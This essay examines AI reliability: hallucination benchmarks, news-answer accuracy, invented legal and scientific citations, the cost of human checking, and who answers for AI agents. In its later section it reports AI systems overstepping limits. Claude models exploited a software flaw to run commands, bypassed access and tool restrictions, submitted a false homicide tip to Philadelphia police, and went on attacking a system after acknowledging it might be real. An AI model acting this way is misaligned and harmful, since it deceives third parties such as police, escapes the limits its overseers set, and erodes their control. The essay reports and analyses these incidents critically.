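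The results improved greatly within about a year. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. The real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores, because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy.

Fable got 79% of the questions right and scored 67, which means it got about 12% wrong. So it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, although it was told that declining was better. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest such rate, at 4%. But a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. A program that could only print "I don't know" would have a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is in third place at 8%.

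Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Compare Fable with an imaginary cautious model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 2 wrong and declines the rest. Fable scores higher on the published measure, 67 to 48. But if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, Fable scores 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 and the cautious model scores 50 − 9 × 2 = 32. About 13% of Fable's answers are wrong (leaving out the partly correct ones), compared with 4% of the cautious model's. Someone looking up the dose of a medicine should prefer the cautious model, even though it will often decline to answer. Fable might also decline more often if the instructions mentioned a heavier penalty, but this test doesn't measure that.

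All these rates come from difficult questions put to models working from memory. They are higher than the rates in everyday use, when most people ask easier questions and most chatbots can search the web.

### Questions about the news

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a study of how chatbots answer questions about the news. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions in 14 languages and collected 2,709 answers. Journalists judged the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

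The headline figure was that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious problems with sources were the most common, at 31%, and DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports major factual errors in 20%. An answer could be entirely true and still count towards the 45% because it credited the wrong newspaper.

The assistants also differed a lot. In the EBU and BBC report, 72% of Gemini's answers had serious sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%, so the overall figure of 31% doesn't describe any of them very well.

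The journalists were judging a product that competes with their employers, and the broadcasters were pressing regulators to act. Their judgments about which problems were significant therefore call for some caution, though the factual errors call for less because anyone can check them. The study's age is a bigger limitation, since it tested the free assistants of 2025 and developers have replaced their models since. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly because AI was changing so fast.

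### Invented cases and invented papers

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief against the airline Avianca that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has kept a database of similar cases since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

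Lawyers have not stopped using AI, which would have been another explanation. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Nadia Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Hicks adds that most of the cases in the database involve people who represent themselves.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a court case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and it leaves out mere accusations. It misses invented citations that nobody looked up, so it is a poor measure of how often AI invents cases. Courts may also take months to rule on the ones that are discovered, so the counts for the latest quarters may still rise.

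Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park checked citations in millions of American legal filings from 2015 to 2025 to estimate how common invalid citations are. Their abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), reports no spike after chatbots appeared. About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before chatbots.

This doesn't show that AI invented few cases. If invented cases made up 0.2% of all citations, the defective share would rise from 6% to 6.2%, which would be easy to miss. It also doesn't show that people are as bad as the models. A citation with the wrong year is defective, but a reader can usually still find the case, which is impossible if the case was invented.

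The increase is easier to see in science. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. References to papers that don't exist rose sharply once scientists began using language models, to a cautious estimate of 146,932 in 2025. They were more common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI help. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The invented references also gave extra credit to scholars who were already prominent, probably because famous names appear often in reference lists.

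### What a search can and can't repair

Chatbots can get rare facts right by searching the web. A birthday that appears once in an old obituary is hard to learn from training, but a chatbot can still report it correctly if its search finds the obituary.

Searching also makes it much easier to catch invented sources. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether AI systems could find them. CITP Blog's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* gives the results for GPT-5 when it could search legal databases and the web:

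| Planted error | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|
| Case that doesn't exist | 100% |
| Wrong case name | 97.1% |
| Real case, wrong description of what it decided | 84.0% |
| Real case, wrong quotation | 82.6% |

With search, the system found 82.8% of the errors overall, almost 20 percentage points more than without it. It also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in briefs from before language models. These figures don't show how often it raised a false alarm, and a system that flagged every citation would also find every error. But the pattern makes sense, because checking whether a case supports a claim requires interpreting the judgment, while checking whether the case exists only requires looking it up.

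Sobel, Liu and Park make a similar distinction between two requirements for a good citation. The source has to exist, and the citation has to describe it defensibly. Search is very good at the first and only fairly good at the second. If a brief misdescribes two real cases, and a checker has an independent 84% chance of spotting each error, the checker will miss at least one about 29% of the time.

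Legal research tools had the same weakness earlier. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh 2025) tested LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products that searched legal databases before answering. These products hallucinated less than GPT-4, but still did so between 17% and 33% of the time. The systems are old now, so the rates are probably out of date.

A false description of a real source can be harder to get rid of than an invented source. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the defendants in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* complained that the other side's brief contained invented quotations. The other side's lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without checking its citations, and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Checking only that the cases existed would not have caught the problem in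 either version.

A search can also find a page that is wrong or out of date. If the parking website still shows last year's deadline, a chatbot that accurately reports what the page says will give the wrong date without hallucinating.

### Would understanding help?

Better reasoning corrects some errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. Someone who understands a subject can also rule out false statements that conflict with other facts. For example, a historian who knows when a railway opened can tell that a letter describing a journey on it must have been written after that date.

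But she can't work out the birthday of a clerk who sold the tickets. No general principle connects a person with a date of birth, so understanding everything else about the period wouldn't help. It would help if she recognised that she didn't know and said so. Understanding a subject may make that easier, but people who understand it also bluff, as students do in exams, or are careless. Lawyers understand what a citation is for, yet 6% of the citations in American filings were defective before lawyers had chatbots.

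A telephone directory is reliable without understanding anything, but Floridi's advice assumes that reliable information requires understanding. To be reliable about a fact that someone has already recorded, a system only needs to find the record and copy it correctly, or report that it found none.

Understanding matters more when no source answers the question as asked. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit because she painted a wall. The chatbot may find the right court decision, but it still has to work out whether a decision about a broken window applies to paint. A system that lacked even functional understanding would probably get many such questions wrong, however good its search was. GPT-5 was also more likely to miss this kind of error when it checked the briefs.

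### A source that stands by what it says

Even a model that was always right would lack the accountability that people usually expect from an authority. Suppose a passenger asks a chatbot when the last train leaves, and it correctly replies 23:14, the time given in the railway's timetable. The chatbot has only reported what the railway intends. The railway has said in its timetable that it will run the train, so the passenger can point to the page and complain if no train comes.

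A source can also have authority without being accurate. If a clerk writes the wrong date on a birth certificate, schools and passport offices still go by the certificate until someone corrects it, rather than by the word of a stranger who happens to know the real date. The certificate has authority because of who issued it and because there is a known way to correct it.

A chatbot's answer from memory is more like the stranger's. The model usually can't identify which of its billions of training sentences an answer came from. It may also give a different answer the next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the three birthdays. If a reader finds a mistake in an encyclopedia and the editors correct it, everyone who later opens that page sees the correction. If she corrects a chatbot, it will probably apologise, but the next person to ask may get the same wrong answer.

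A model can avoid much of this by pointing to a source that does have authority. Readers then don't have to take the model's word for anything, because they can check the source themselves. This works only if the source is real, readers can open it, and it agrees with the answer. A guide that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists ways assistants fall short, including inventing links, citing sources that readers can't easily access, and crediting an outlet for a story it had only reprinted.

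Crediting a false claim to a real source can do more harm than giving no source. A reader who sees a claim credited to the BBC will reasonably trust it as much as she trusts the BBC, even though the BBC never made it. She could follow the link to check, but she may not bother because the link is there.

The source also has to be independent of the model. When the court in the Avianca case questioned the decisions that ChatGPT had invented, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written.

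## Who checks the output and who answers for it

One of the lawyers in the Avianca case checked whether a decision was real by asking ChatGPT. Floridi recommended a better arrangement in 2023, in which a person uses the model and supplies the judgement it lacks. This works only if checking the output takes less effort than producing it, and if the person knows enough to check it and does so.

We can estimate the effort roughly. Suppose a task takes W minutes by hand, and checking the model's version takes C minutes. If the model is wrong with probability q, and the person then does the task herself, the model saves time on average when

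C + qW < W, or C < (1 − q)W

For a one-hour task and a model that is wrong 20% of the time, checking has to take less than 48 minutes.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. It takes a while to discover that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but checking the multiplication is quick. The effort of checking can also depend on the answer. Suppose a tenant asks a model whether her 90-page lease lets the landlord raise the rent. If the answer is yes and cites a clause on page 61, she can check it by reading that page, but if the answer is that there is no such clause, she has to read the whole lease.

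### A proof, a program, a brief and a rash

| Output | What a check takes | Who can do it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Running a proof checker | Anyone with a suitable computer | That the theorem isn't the one people wanted |
| Computer program | Running tests | Anyone who can write good tests | Mistakes in cases that nobody tested |
| Legal brief | Looking up and reading each case | A lawyer | A subtle misreading of a judgment |
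| Medical answer | An examination, perhaps with tests | A doctor, but not usually the patient | A rare illness, or one at an early stage |

A formal proof is the easiest output to check. Tests for a program may run in seconds, but somebody has to think of them. Suppose a program charges library fines of 20p a day and passes its tests for books returned on time and three days late. If nobody tests a book returned two days early, the program may calculate a fine of minus 40p. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) treats tests as essential for code written by AI, because a later change can break something that used to work. It also warns that AI agents sometimes alter data that scientists have already verified, and recommends checking results with an ordinary script instead of an agent where possible.

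The slow part of checking a legal brief is reading the judgments it cites, which may take a lawyer an hour each. People who represent themselves can read the judgments too, but they are more likely to misread them.

A woman who asks a chatbot whether her rash needs treatment is in the worst position to check the answer. She would have to see a doctor, which she was probably trying to avoid by asking. Waiting isn't much of a test either. If the chatbot tells her to ignore the rash and the rash fades, the advice may still have been bad, because many rashes fade without treatment.

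### When a person makes the answer worse

Even a careful and knowledgeable reviewer can lower the accuracy of the result. Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly. The reviewer corrects a share s of its mistakes, but also replaces a share r of its right answers with wrong ones. The final accuracy is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)s

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a model's mistakes but wrongly overrules one in ten of its right answers. She would raise the accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time to 74%, but lower the accuracy of one that is right 90% of the time to 86%. To improve the better model's accuracy, she would have to overrule fewer than one in 18 of its right answers.

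Experiments have found a similar pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better at the task than the system, and to hurt when the system was better:

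| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Many of these systems were simple classifiers from before ChatGPT, so the averages are a poor guide to working with the models of 2026. But people were a hindrance when the system was better than they were at the task, and that has become more common. In Microsoft's study of very hard medical cases, for example, the AI system was right more than twice as often as the physicians. If a physician overruled the system whenever she disagreed with it, the final diagnoses would be only as accurate as her own.

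A person can also get a worse answer by describing the problem badly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35%, which was no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some left out important symptoms, and some didn't act on a correct suggestion.

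The models in that trial, such as GPT-4o, are old now. A newer one may ask better questions, but it would still depend on the patient's answers. The trial's result is a problem for Floridi's arrangement, because people were supposed to supply the judgement, and people using the model did far worse than the model alone.

### Reading a confident answer

Reviewers can also fail by agreeing too easily. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though they didn't make the answers more accurate. Trusting a longer explanation is fairly sensible with human speakers, since someone who doesn't know how a gearbox works will struggle to explain it at length. But a model can write a long, fluent explanation whether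 or not its answer is right.

Expertise doesn't fully protect against this. In a small 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues offered a language model's advice on six cases to 44 physicians who had all taken a course on using AI. For half the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored about 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others, which shows that people who were able to spot the errors often missed them. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that the physicians would have been better off without the model.

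Better models may make this problem worse. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time, and its user checks every answer and catches 80% of the mistakes. Four wrong answers in 100 get through. Her next model is wrong only 5% of the time, so she stops checking, and five in 100 get through.

Checking a random sample takes less work, but the sample has to be fairly large. If she checks 60 answers and finds no mistakes, the model could still be wrong 5% of the time. At that error rate, the chance of 60 right answers in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

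Scientists check AI output unevenly. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes interviews with 14 scientists who programmed with AI. They mostly ran the code and looked at the output, read the code line by line, or asked the tool to explain what it had done. The last check is the weakest because the explanation can be wrong.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, for example by asking it to clarify, check or revise something. They did so more often when the request needed more expertise. The follow-up rate doesn't measure how much they checked, because a scientist may test an answer in the laboratory without mentioning it to the chatbot. Asking the chatbot to check itself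 also counts as a follow-up, though it isn't an independent check.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Checking AI output takes up part of the time that AI saves scientists. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

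About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about a quarter said it had shrunk. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and AI raises the number of promising ones from ten to fifteen. The backlog then grows by five a month, and the laboratory makes no more discoveries than before unless it gets better at choosing what to test.

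Checking output is much slower in some fields than in others. Codreanu pointed out to Hall that a biologist who wants to check a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it in a living system. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* suggests that even in programming, where tests are easy to run, checking code may be replacing writing it as the slowest part of a project.

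These figures probably make AI look more useful than it is. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users, and most of the researchers work for Google. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) also states that the seven-hour average covers only the scientists who reported saving time overall.

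### A false tip to the police

People can check a text before they use it, but an action may take effect before anyone has checked it. The secretary who gave a booking system her choir's bank card can't approve every click if the system runs while she sleeps. She could let it search freely and require her approval only before it spends money or sends a message, because those steps are hard to undo.

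Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what can happen without such approval. During tests and the company's own work, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on their own web tool. One also submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

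According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the Philadelphia police's tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

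ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The tip never reached detectives because something had marked it as spam, but officials didn't explain what.

This looks like a good example of what Floridi means by acting without understanding. The model wrote a plausible witness statement and gave no sign of understanding that detectives might act on it. That fits Anthropic's explanation that Claude seemed to be producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

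But a person could make the same mistake. A trainee testing forms on a long list of websites might type made-up text into a police form without thinking about who will read it. She knows what the police do but doesn't apply that knowledge. A single case can't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Researchers could learn more by varying the page. If the model sent made-up text through a newsletter form but left the police form alone, it would show some grasp of the difference.

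The other cases fit Floridi's description less well. Anthropic classes most of the behaviours as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). To get around a restriction, a system has to work out what the restriction blocks and find a route it leaves open, which takes some functional understanding.

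Anthropic had tried something close to an experiment on earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions had described the exercises as simulations. Researchers edited the record of one exercise to make it clearer that the target was real. If Claude Mythos 5 had attacked only because it misread the situation, the clearer evidence should have stopped it. It carried on, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

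Floridi could reply that the acknowledgement was only more text, and a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its computation. But people also do things they know may cause harm, so the fact that the model continued isn't in itself a sign that it didn't understand.

How to prevent these failures depends on their cause. Clearer instructions may be enough if a system misreads its situation, and one more line about forms might have prevented the false tip. But they may not help with a system that recognises a restriction and gets around it, which needs limits that it can't get around. Anthropic is changing its training but accepts that this isn't enough on its own, at least for now. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

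### Blame and the word "agent"

The Philadelphia police criticized the company's delay rather than complaining to Claude, and said that technology companies must keep their systems from submitting false information.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, think that agency depends on this sort of reaction. On their view, something is an agent when people treat it as answerable for what it does. They deny that agency is a property, like memory, that a model can have more or less of. They draw on the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control and plan one's behaviour and to anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, and that the agent has rights and duties.

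Timaite and Castelle compared this with six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included controlling and planning behaviour, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any part of accountability. To show that current systems also lack accountability, they ask whether we would blame a model for a failure or expect it to return a gift. They think talk of AI agents is premature if those questions sound absurd.

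They also think the word "agent" is convenient for companies, because saying "the agent" made a mistake may make the people who built and sold it seem less to blame. They warn of "agency washing", in which companies use legal personhood for AI agents to avoid liability for what their products do.

Air Canada has already tried something similar. In 2022 its chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which was against the airline's policy. When he asked for the money, the airline denied liability for what the chatbot had told him. A Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to compensate him.

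The case shows that the worry is realistic, but also that the argument can fail. Ordinary law already makes some people liable for what other agents do. A bus driver is fully an agent, yet if she carelessly drives into a garden wall, her employer usually has to pay for the damage. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite legal work that would apply the same principle to AI agents, which have no money of their own.

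Floridi, by contrast, thinks law and policy need to recognise a new kind of agency. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, his earlier paper with Sanders, separates accountability from responsibility. An artificial agent is accountable for a harm if it is the source of that harm, and people can then modify, disconnect or delete the agent. Responsibility, which makes someone deserve blame, also requires the right mental states. By these definitions, Claude was accountable for the false tip but not responsible for it. Timaite and Castelle, who use "accountable" to mean having to answer to other people, would deny that Claude was accountable, but neither view excuses Anthropic.

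Floridi's new category has some merit. Nobody at Anthropic wrote the tip or asked for it, and harm from a tool doesn't usually come about that way. Rules for such systems have to cover things that rules for hammers don't, such as which actions need approval, what records a company keeps and how soon it has to report an incident. But legislators could apply these rules to any unsupervised software that sends forms or spends money, without deciding whether it is an agent.

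Timaite and Castelle favour licensing and cite California, which has both granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars. Floridi could also support licensing, since a licence can set out what a system may do and who pays if it causes damage.

Any such scheme depends on outsiders finding out what happened. Anthropic discovered the false tip and disclosed it voluntarily. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for credible third-party verification.

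Deciding who should pay is harder when several parties contributed to the mistake. If the choir's booking system buys 40 tickets to the wrong city, the fault might lie with the model's developer, the company that connected the model to the airlines, or the secretary who wrote the request. One principle from the economics of law is that whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply should pay for it. For the false tip, that was Anthropic. For the choir, it is probably the booking company, which could have shown the secretary the destination and price before using her card.
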